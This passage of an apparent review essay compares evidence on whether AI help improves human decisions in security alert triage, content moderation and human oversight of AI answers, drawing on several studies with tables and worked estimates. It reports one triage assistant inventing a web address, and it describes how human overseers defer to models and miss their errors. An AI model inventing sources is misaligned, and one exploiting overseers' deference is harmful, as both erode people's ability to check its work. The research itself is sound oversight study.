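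The analysts reused some or all of the AI's text in 91% of the reports. They were more independent about its conclusions, keeping its verdict in 67% of cases and its recommended action in 69%. The study's figures on agreement and disagreement imply the following breakdown:

| AI's verdict | Cases | Analyst filed as benign | Analyst filed as uncertain | Analyst filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
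| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Some of the changes drew on knowledge that the AI lacked. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts filed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule for software that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often run such software, though it might be alarming on a company network. In another case, the alert mentioned a malware sample as background information, and the AI treated the sample as if it were on the computer under investigation. The analyst closed that case as benign.

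The analysts made 34 verdicts less serious and two more serious, and they overturned none of the AI's 38 benign verdicts. Those 38 may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But analysts who trusted the AI's clearances too much, as those in the phishing trial did, would also have left them unchanged. Someone would have to investigate the 38 cases again to find out whether the AI was right.

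Banstola and colleagues read the AI's working to look for claims that its searches did not support. They found one invented web address, which an analyst had discovered by asking the AI where it came from. This tested whether the drafts matched the evidence the AI had collected, but nobody independently checked whether it had collected enough or reached the right verdict. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts could not judge the AI's accuracy independently, because it had influenced them, and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the cases.

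The high rate of reuse is therefore evidence that analysts found the drafts useful, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks they caught. At first, analysts used the assistant for only three cases in more than four weeks. They wanted to see the original results, so the researchers added screenshots of the pages that the AI had consulted. Use then rose to a peak of 65% of one week's alerts. Screenshots let analysts confirm a result quickly, but they don't show searches that the AI failed to run. In 12 cases, analysts had to find missing details about a device, user or message themselves.

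The time savings are also uncertain. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time per alert. They timed the work with AI but had only the analysts' own estimates for work without it.

| Analyst | Median time with AI | Analyst's estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar alert |
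| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine alert, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The times with AI include interruptions, so they may understate the savings. But analysts chose which alerts to give the AI and may have picked the easier ones. People can also be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, as the software developers in METR's experiment were. A5 reported saving ten minutes per alert, but the recorded times don't clearly show a saving.

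A2 said the saved time made it possible to examine alerts in more depth. This could help analysts find more attacks, but the study did not measure whether it did.

### Asking for evidence instead of a verdict

Of the 3,090 questions that Singh and colleagues collected from analysts at eSentire in 2023 and 2024, only about 4% asked GPT-4 whether something was malicious or a threat. Most asked for explanations or help with writing. The researchers interpret this as a preference for evidence over verdicts, and recommend that tools leave out the verdict when an analyst is investigating.

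That may be good advice, but the setting could also explain the 4%. GPT-4 could not search eSentire's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It therefore lacked much of the information it needed to judge an alert, and analysts had little reason to ask it to. The university's assistant had access to the logs and gave a verdict on every alert, and its users kept most of those verdicts. Singh and colleagues had no data on speed or accuracy, so their study cannot show whether the explanations helped analysts catch attacks.

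Practitioners' own accounts suggest that many are cautious about AI. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about AI in security work, written between late 2022 and September 2025. Posters mostly described using AI to support their decisions and rarely let it act alone. Many said it saved effort, but they also complained about unreliable answers and the work of checking them. The researchers could not confirm who the posters were, and people who discuss new tools online may not be typical of the profession.

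### More attacks for the same teams

Security teams now face more AI-assisted attacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in them since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use AI agents to run hacking tools that security testers originally developed, which makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Three weeks earlier, the centre's head, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

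The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were already known. Detection rules and AI agents that recognise the usual methods should therefore still work, and an AI's miss rate need not rise. But even at the same miss rate, more attacks would get through if there were more of them. If the number of malicious emails in the worked example doubled, the AI would clear 48 instead of 24.

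Reading a shorter list also helps less when attacks are more common, because analysts have more flagged emails to read and there is less harmless mail for the AI to filter out. In Bono's estimates for an agent that makes no mistakes, the gain in attacks found per minute falls from 6.5 times to 4.0 times when the share of malicious emails rises from 12% to 20%.

Faster attacks strengthen the argument for letting AI close alerts, because delays in the queue matter more. But when attackers are also more persistent, wrongly closing an alert does more harm.

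## In content moderation, does AI help reviewers make better decisions?

AI helps moderators find the posts most likely to break the rules, but whether it helps them judge those posts correctly is much less certain. Few experiments have tested this with working moderators, and even trained people often disagree about the correct judgement.

### How a post reaches a moderator

A classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, removes clear violations and ranks the rest for moderators. Moderators also handle users' reports and appeals, according to *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). Large language models can also shorten the queue. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta uses them to take posts out of the queue when it is sure they break no rule. Its moderators can then concentrate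 on likelier violations.

If the software wrongly removes a post, its author may appeal, but a harmful post that it wrongly clears may get no further review. A platform that judges its AI by users' appeals will therefore hear far more about wrongful removals than about harmful posts left up.

### When is a decision wrong?

Whether a post is hate speech depends on a definition and on how someone reads the post, whereas a security alert either came from an attack or did not, even if it takes months to find out. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, using a codebook based on Twitter's own policy. Their agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

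When people disagree this much, a moderator's catch rate depends on whose labels count as correct. The rate can also change even if the posts stay the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples used for the estimate.

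### A video flagged 45 times

In May 2023, a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a video on Facebook of a politician addressing parliament. The politician called for hanging 50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges and 50 bureaucrats, according to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). The outlet repeated those words in the caption, and people shared the post about 20,000 times.

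The Oversight Board rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta. One of its cases, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), concerned a video that Meta's automated systems flagged 45 times between June and September. Ordinary reviewers looked at two of those reports. One found no violation, and the other decided that the video broke the rule against inciting violence. The video stayed up in the meantime because the outlet that posted it belonged to a programme called cross-check, which gives some accounts' posts an additional review.

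Meta's specialists then found no violation, and the board agreed in April 2024. The outlet was reporting on a speech, which Meta's rules allowed, and the politician was speaking figuratively. The speech compared Pakistan's crisis to a flood that the ancient Egyptians would have stopped with human sacrifice, and it included the speaker among the officials to be sacrificed. Experts told the board that such language is common in Pakistani politics.

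The same systems repeatedly flagged the same video, so the 45 flags were not independent of one another. But each flag that reaches a person adds another chance of a mistake. If every reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly ruling against a harmless post, and they judged independently, two reviews would produce at least one wrong ruling 19% of the time, and 45 reviews would do so 99% of the time. An outlet outside the cross-check programme might well have lost its post after the second review.

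Knowledge of the outlet, the rest of the speech and the country's politics settled the case. An AI that only ranks posts or displays a verdict does not give a reviewer any of that knowledge.

### One day on Twitter

To get a representative picture of how often moderation fails, Tonneau and colleagues started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. They sampled original tweets in eight languages, plus tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. To keep the labellers attentive, they planted four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets. Anyone who missed one had to label the whole batch again.

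On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which amounts to about 225,000 across all eight in a single day. Five months later, in February 2023, about 80% of the hateful tweets in the sample were still online.

The 20% that had disappeared overstates what Twitter did, because the data do not distinguish tweets deleted by the platform from those deleted by users. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. After adjusting for other features of the tweets and accounts, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was at most about three points. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear if they called for violence or attracted more attention.

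Twitter could have removed some hate in the ten minutes before the researchers collected the tweets. To check, they searched the whole day's tweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a religious group. They found five genuine examples still online, so any immediate removal was incomplete. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in late October 2022 also fell within the five months. The researchers attribute most of the result to the earlier management, whose moderation team stayed for about a month after the tweets appeared, the period when most enforcement normally happens.

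### Good at sorting, poor at deciding

To see whether AI could have done better by itself, Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used hate speech classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released long after 2022, on the labelled tweets. At every setting, the software either missed much of the hate or flagged large numbers of acceptable tweets. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate, but very little of what it flagged was hateful.

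Many of the false alarms were insults or profanity that did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Other false alarms quoted hateful language without endorsing it, or depended on context. GPT-5.1 judged each tweet from only its text and a short definition, so newer models, or models given the surrounding conversation, may do better.

Tonneau and colleagues argue that disagreement between people limits how well any classifier can do, but their own figures suggest that it is not the only limit. The next table shows labellers' agreement and the best classifier's average precision. Average precision summarises what share of flagged tweets are hateful as the software flags more tweets, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

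| Language | Agreement between people | Best classifier's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The software did worst on Turkish tweets, even though people agreed most about them. It did second best in Spanish, where people agreed least. The comparison is rough because the agreement figures also cover the distinction between offensive and neutral tweets. But the poor result in Turkish seems to reflect a poor Turkish classifier more than vagueness in the idea of hate.

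The same classifiers were far more useful for triage. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If 100,000 tweets included 290 hateful ones, moderators who read the 3,200 top-scoring tweets would see about 145 hateful tweets, or one in every 22 they read. If they read 3,200 tweets at random, they would see about nine. Sorting therefore shows moderators about 16 times as many hateful tweets for the same amount of reading, which also makes those tweets less rare in what they review. The other 145 hateful tweets would be among the remaining 96,800, which moderators may never read.

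### Is human review the limit?

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a team that works through such a ranking. They multiplied each tweet's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its interactions (likes, replies and shares) in the first ten minutes, so that popular hate came near the top. The number of tweets that a team can review in a day is

M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators, r is the number of tweets each reads per hour, h is the hours each works and k is the number of people who review each tweet. With 100 tweets an hour, eight-hour days and three people per tweet, each moderator adds about 267 finished tweets a day.

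With the staffing the company reported, the simulated team prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. English, French and German users gained meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users gained almost none.

With the same software, more moderators would have prevented much more exposure to hate, because users' attention was concentrated on a small share of hateful tweets. Two-thirds of hateful tweets drew no interactions in their first ten minutes, and 11% drew 80% of all interactions with hate. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The researchers therefore conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because detection is technically impossible.

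The argument is persuasive about affordability but weaker about technology. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar protection, partly because there were more Arabic tweets and partly because the software ranked them less well. A better Arabic classifier would have reduced the number of moderators needed, so technical limits and staffing limits are hard to separate.

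The simulation also leaves out the reviewers' mistakes. It counts every hateful tweet that reaches a moderator as caught, and it ignores harmless tweets that moderators wrongly remove. The number of people needed to prevent 80% of exposure in all eight languages then depends entirely on how fast they work and how many of them read each tweet:

| People per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators needed | Share of annual revenue |
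|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |

In this table, one fast reviewer protects users as well as three slow ones. Suppose instead that each reviewer recognises 80% of the hateful tweets they read. If three reviewers judge independently and the majority decides, they recognise about 90%. A single reviewer would then prevent 64% of exposure and a group of three about 72%. Tonneau and colleagues chose three slow reviewers as their main case to keep human error low, but they did not measure that error.

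Two other assumptions affect the 24.5% estimate. The researchers had no staffing figures by language for 2022, so they used X's figures from autumn 2023, after large job cuts, and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate. The 2022 team was probably larger. The researchers also used interactions in the first ten minutes as a stand-in for later exposure. Moderators cannot undo those first interactions, so the estimate holds only if early attention predicts who will see the tweet afterwards and if moderators act quickly.

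### Do explanations help professionals?

A better queue changes which posts moderators see. To learn whether AI also improves their decisions, researchers have to compare how people judge similar posts with and without it.

Calabrese and colleagues tested this with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 English posts. The moderators saw 800 posts with no help, 800 with the text of the rule each post had supposedly broken, and 800 with tags marking the words that mattered, such as the group under attack and the phrase that dehumanised it.

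The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of about 18 seconds. A moderator could finish about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. The rule text saved no time, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of help. Without help, individual moderators agreed with the dataset's labels on 73% to 92% of posts.

This looks like a small gain in speed with no loss of quality, but the experiment tested only some of the ways AI can mislead. The researchers paired 10% of the posts with wrong explanations, but those posts really were hateful. Moderators only had to decide whether a post broke the rules, so anyone who trusted a wrong explanation would still have given the right answer. Another 10% of posts were harmless but appeared with an explanation of why they were supposedly hateful, and only these tested over-reliance.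 No hateful post was labelled harmless, which is the kind of error that analysts in Bono's phishing trial handled worst. And since 90% of the posts broke the rules, moderators did not face the long runs of harmless items that make people search less carefully.

The tags also came from people, because the best model for producing such explanations at the time scored only 53% on a standard accuracy measure (F1). Calabrese and colleagues added errors to the human annotations to imitate a better model. Current models may well reach that quality, but the 7.4% figure comes from a 2024 study that simulated the AI's help.

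### Suggestions in disputes between customers and shops

AI advice can change a reviewer's biases as well as their speed. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied disputes on Dianping, a Chinese review site where customers complain and merchants reply. Dianping asks ordinary users to vote on which side is more reasonable. The researchers recruited 50 people from the public, average age 26, to judge 70 disputes each. Half the participants also saw a suggested verdict with reasons, supposedly from an AI. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, based on earlier users' votes, so that the varying quality of real models would not affect the results.

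Participants saw some disputes in their original form and others with one persuasive device added, such as a threat or an appeal to the site's rules. The added words did not change the facts, so Li and colleagues counted any shift they caused towards the merchant as a bias. The next table shows the average shift towards the merchant, divided by how much the shift varied between disputes.

| Device added | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
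|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Extra length | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Appeal to platform rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Link to an outside source | Not significant | 0.31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the suggestions reduced the first four biases, strengthened the fifth and introduced the sixth. The effect was clearest for threats. One participant said the reasons given with the suggestion highlighted the threatening language and reminded them to judge without emotion. On this measure, the biases from compensation and extra length barely changed, although people with suggestions sided with the merchant less often when compensation came up.

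The links led nowhere, there was no AI, and nobody had verified them. Even so, a participant explained that the links had seemed more trustworthy because they believed the AI had verified them. This fits Skitka's view that people make less effort when they share a job with a computer.

The experiment cannot show whether moderators would catch an AI's mistakes, because every suggestion agreed with the earlier users' verdict. It also measured how far people's judgements moved, not whether they were right, so a reviewer who was less swayed by threats might still pick the wrong side.

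### Fewer decisions for people

While researchers study how to help moderators, platforms are handing some of their decisions to AI. Large language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review by mid-2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Tonneau and colleagues cite an October 2024 Reuters report that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs as it shifted to AI moderation.

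Meta says its new AI systems moderate content better than people do. In early tests in March 2026, they found twice as much content that broke the rules on adult sexual solicitation as human teams did, with over 60% fewer errors, according to a summary on daily.dev, a technology news site. Dupré reports that in November Meta gave smaller average gains for violating content in general, with its AI making 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finding 10% more violations.

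Some of Meta's employees, however, told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that it should leave up. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee told the newspaper that it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could fix a mistake.

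Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90% of a platform's posts are in languages the AI handles well, where its error rate is 8%, and the rest are in languages where its error rate is 15%. If human moderators have a 10% error rate in both groups, the AI would make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but speakers of the smaller languages would face 50% more. An average error rate would not show this difference. The employees were anonymous, and each may have known only part of the system. Meta was testing its own product and has a financial reason to prefer AI.

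As with Amazon's investigation agent, even a fair test of AI against human moderators would not show how well the two perform together. Testing that would require a third group, moderators working with the AI, to see whether they correct its mistakes or repeat them.

### What published error rates leave out

Meta began publishing a global error rate for removals in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. This second figure is so low mainly because most posts are harmless and would never be considered for removal. Meta says the rate was broadly steady in the next quarter, except that a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

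These figures combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so readers cannot tell from them whether software or people made the mistakes, or how often a moderator corrected the AI.

They also cover only what Meta removed. In January 2025, the company announced that it would stop scanning automatically for every kind of violation, because this had caused too many mistakes. A platform can improve its record on removals by removing less. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts and 200 are mistakes. If it then removes only the 500 clearest cases, 50 of which are mistakes, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But it removes 450 posts that break the rules instead of 800, so 350 more stay up. Whether users are better off depends on how harmful those 350 posts are.

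*Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) explains that EU law treats human involvement as one of the safeguards for users. Appeals seem to offer an independent check, but reversal rates are hard to interpret. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 30 of the wrongful removals and 20 of the correct ones, and the platform restores 24 posts, all of them wrongly removed. It has reversed 48% of the appealed removals and 2.4% of all removals, though the true error rate was 10%. The platform would restore fewer posts if appealing became harder, or if the people who handle appeals deferred more to the AI's original verdict, even if its moderation got no better.

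To estimate how much harmful content remains, a platform has to label a random sample of posts. Meta plans to use AI for part of this measurement too, starting with its next reports. That could make larger samples practical. But if the AI that labels the sample misses the same kinds of harmful posts as the AI that moderates the platform, it will count those posts as harmless and the estimate will be too low.

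## Does AI help people judge the answers of AI models?

People often judge a model's answers better with AI help than alone, but rarely better than someone who accepts every answer. Many experiments leave out this second comparison, although people are involved in scalable oversight to find the model's mistakes. The best result so far comes from a Google DeepMind study that gave people only the cases where an AI was unsure and showed them evidence without a verdict, but the evidence stopped helping once they had practised the task.

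### Early hopes

Bowman and colleagues reported the first encouraging result in 2022. They had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions tested factual knowledge and came from the MMLU benchmark. Others came from the QuALITY benchmark and were about long stories that people had only five minutes to look through. People using the model scored higher than the model alone or people alone. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues suggested had helped.

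Two years later, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues found that it caught more bugs than people paid to review code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, and settings that made it report more real bugs also made it report more false ones. People who used CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than it did alone, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that they caught no more real ones.

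### How deferring can look like oversight

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment to see what people had contributed. On the factual questions, longer conversations were more likely to end in a wrong answer, whereas the opposite might be expected if cross-examining the model helped. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. It did not appear for the stories, where people could not already know the answer.

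Recchia and colleagues suggest that people achieved part of the original gain with a simple strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The evidence is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

The strategy can produce a good score without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest. An early model gets 70% right in both groups. A later model gets 99% right on the questions the person knows and 80% right on the others.

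| | With the early model | With the later model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65 right | 65 right |
| Model alone | 70 right | 85.7 right |
| Person who defers when unsure | 79 right | 86 right |
| Model's errors | 30 | 14.3 |
| Errors the person corrects | 9 | 0.3 |

In general, the person's contribution is

gain over the model alone = k(1 − a)

where k is the share of questions the person knows and a is the model's accuracy on those questions. As models learn what people already know, a approaches 1 and the gain disappears. The combined score still rises, from 79 to 86.

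In both cases, the person catches no errors on questions they could not have answered without help, which are the errors scalable oversight is supposed to find.

### Questioning the model directly

Recchia and colleagues wanted to know how people would do with little knowledge of their own. The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail a first experiment with 192 participants. Each participant answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked.

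People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done significantly better by copying them.

Each participant had exactly one question that the model answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly, which gave 192 chances to correct an AI error. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of them (38%), but this overstates how well they checked the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, people succeeded for reasons such as misreporting their own choice or guessing correctly after getting nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the errors, people drew out a contradiction or pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways.

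Half the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others. In their planned tests, Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from the arguments, but people who read them did significantly better on questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

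### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The main experiment gave people better conditions for checking. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The questions again had two possible answers. For each one, participants

1. stated how likely they thought each answer was,
2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always,
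3. revised their estimate,
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and
5. gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The later 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and had clearer permission to spend longer on a question, showed no such difference. Because both the pay and the instructions changed, the experiment can't show whether the money removed the harm.

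On average, both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as a sign it was right.

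One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, which meant "cry" in one option and, according to GPT-4, "scream" in the other. Two of the six suggested research questions were about wording that appeared in both options. A person who looked up those phrases and found them correct would have confirmed part of the AI's explanation without learning anything about which option was better.

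Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. If an AI is right 75% of the time and a search exposes 40% of its errors, finding no error raises the chance that an answer is right to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 83%

But average confidence in the wrong answers should still fall. In this example it would drop from 75% to 50%, because people would reject the 40% of wrong answers that they had exposed. Even a search that never exposed a wrong answer should leave confidence unchanged. The rise in the experiment suggests that people counted facts as support for the AI when those facts didn't show whether it was right, although misleading web pages may also have contributed.

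The quality of the lists was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The share was 55% among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every list had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no way to tell which suggestions were useful.

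Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the assisted groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly chosen, so its results can't show that AI made anyone worse. They do suggest that differences in research skill affected scores far more than any help did.

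Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-choice questions with non-experts, and did not test longer debates. They expect the bias might be weaker with better methods, expert judges or answers that are easier to check, and they say the findings reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

The bias could still be hard to avoid in practice, because raters often know or can guess the model's answer. Someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals may already believe it because they have seen it be right about so much else.

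### Giving people only the uncertain cases

The Google DeepMind study instead divided the work so that people rated only part of it. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, with the majority deciding.

The researchers then trained a version of Gemini to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out exact quotes, explains what they imply about each claim and gives a verdict. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and calculated the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

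The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual members of the public and 80.6% for the majority answer among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low (62% or less), the majority answer was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human raters' majority answer otherwise. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's accuracy alone. In a later round, people rating the uncertain sentences could also see the AI's search results and the quotes it had selected, and accuracy reached 91.3%. The table shows these percentages as approximate numbers of mistakes.

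| Who labels the sentences | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| People only, by majority | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI only | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| AI, with people on the 280 who also see evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

The best arrangement removes about 30% of the AI's mistakes while people rate only 15% of the sentences, which is a gain in both quality and speed. But the figures also imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no person looked at them. Even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. Routing by confidence makes good use of people when an AI has low confidence on the sentences it finds difficult, but it doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence.

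### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each, to find the best way to help with the uncertain sentences. One group had no help. The others saw either some combination of the AI's search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a short debate.

Only one kind of help significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences: the search results with the selected quotes. Three of the conditions show why. (The 45% is an estimate from the other figures.)

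| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The fuller display helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People clearly over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence score. People who saw only the verdict were also less accurate when the AI was wrong, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. All these groups had read repeated warnings that the AI could be misleading.

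Quotes helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. An AI can find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and someone who sees only the page can still answer correctly. The opposing write-ups caused no over-reliance, but people who saw them were right only 64.9% of the time. They had to read twice as much text as anyone else, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it.

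Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar contrast in an experiment on checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some people checked them against the full article, some saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and others read an AI's explanation of why the answer was correct. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People who saw the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people who read the explanations missed more errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be safer for complicated answers, since three paragraphs can leave out something important.

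In the DeepMind study, by contrast, every form of help made people slower, and the search results and quotes were among the slowest. The results probably differ because of what people would have done without help. A reader who would have had to search a whole article saves time when given three paragraphs, but someone who might have made a quick judgement takes longer when given sources to read. An organisation that measured only throughput would have rejected the search results and quotes, even though they were the only form of help that worked.

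Jain and colleagues also offered some people double pay if they reached 80% accuracy. People without help did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, at 67% compared with 61%. But the bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on it too much even when offered the bonus. This counts against the idea that people over-rely on AI only because they have no reason to try harder.

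### What practice changed

The raters came from the same pool throughout, so many of them gained experience. In a third round, people without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first.

These practised raters no longer benefited from the quotes. When they rated the uncertain sentences and the AI labelled the others, accuracy was 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918. The fullest display, with verdicts and confidence scores, reduced individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

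The third round also casts doubt on how much of the earlier success came from the quotes. The 91.3% came from a round open to people who had already taken part, but the 89.3% it was compared with came from the first round, when the task was new. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. The comparison of ten conditions is the fairest test of quotes among beginners, because the groups worked over the same period. Quotes raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences by six points in that comparison, but their benefit among practised raters was close to zero.

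The evidence for the gain from routing is stronger, because the gain appeared with both beginners and experienced raters. However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may look slightly larger than it would on new sentences.

### Why the two studies came out differently

Jain and colleagues' experiment gave people a very different job from Recchia and colleagues', which may be why people seem to add something to a model's answers in the first and nothing in the second. Jain and colleagues' raters saw only the cases on which people were better than the AI, and several people voted on each. Recchia and colleagues' participants worked alone and judged every question, including the many on which GPT-4 was right and they had no relevant knowledge.

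The freelancers and the DeepMind raters also received different information. The freelancers learned GPT-4's answer before they began their research, and got a list of things to look up as help. The most successful raters in the DeepMind study received sources that the AI had already found, and never saw its verdict. Finally, the facts in a chatbot's answer are often easy to find on the web, while a point of evidence law may take training to understand even with the right page open.

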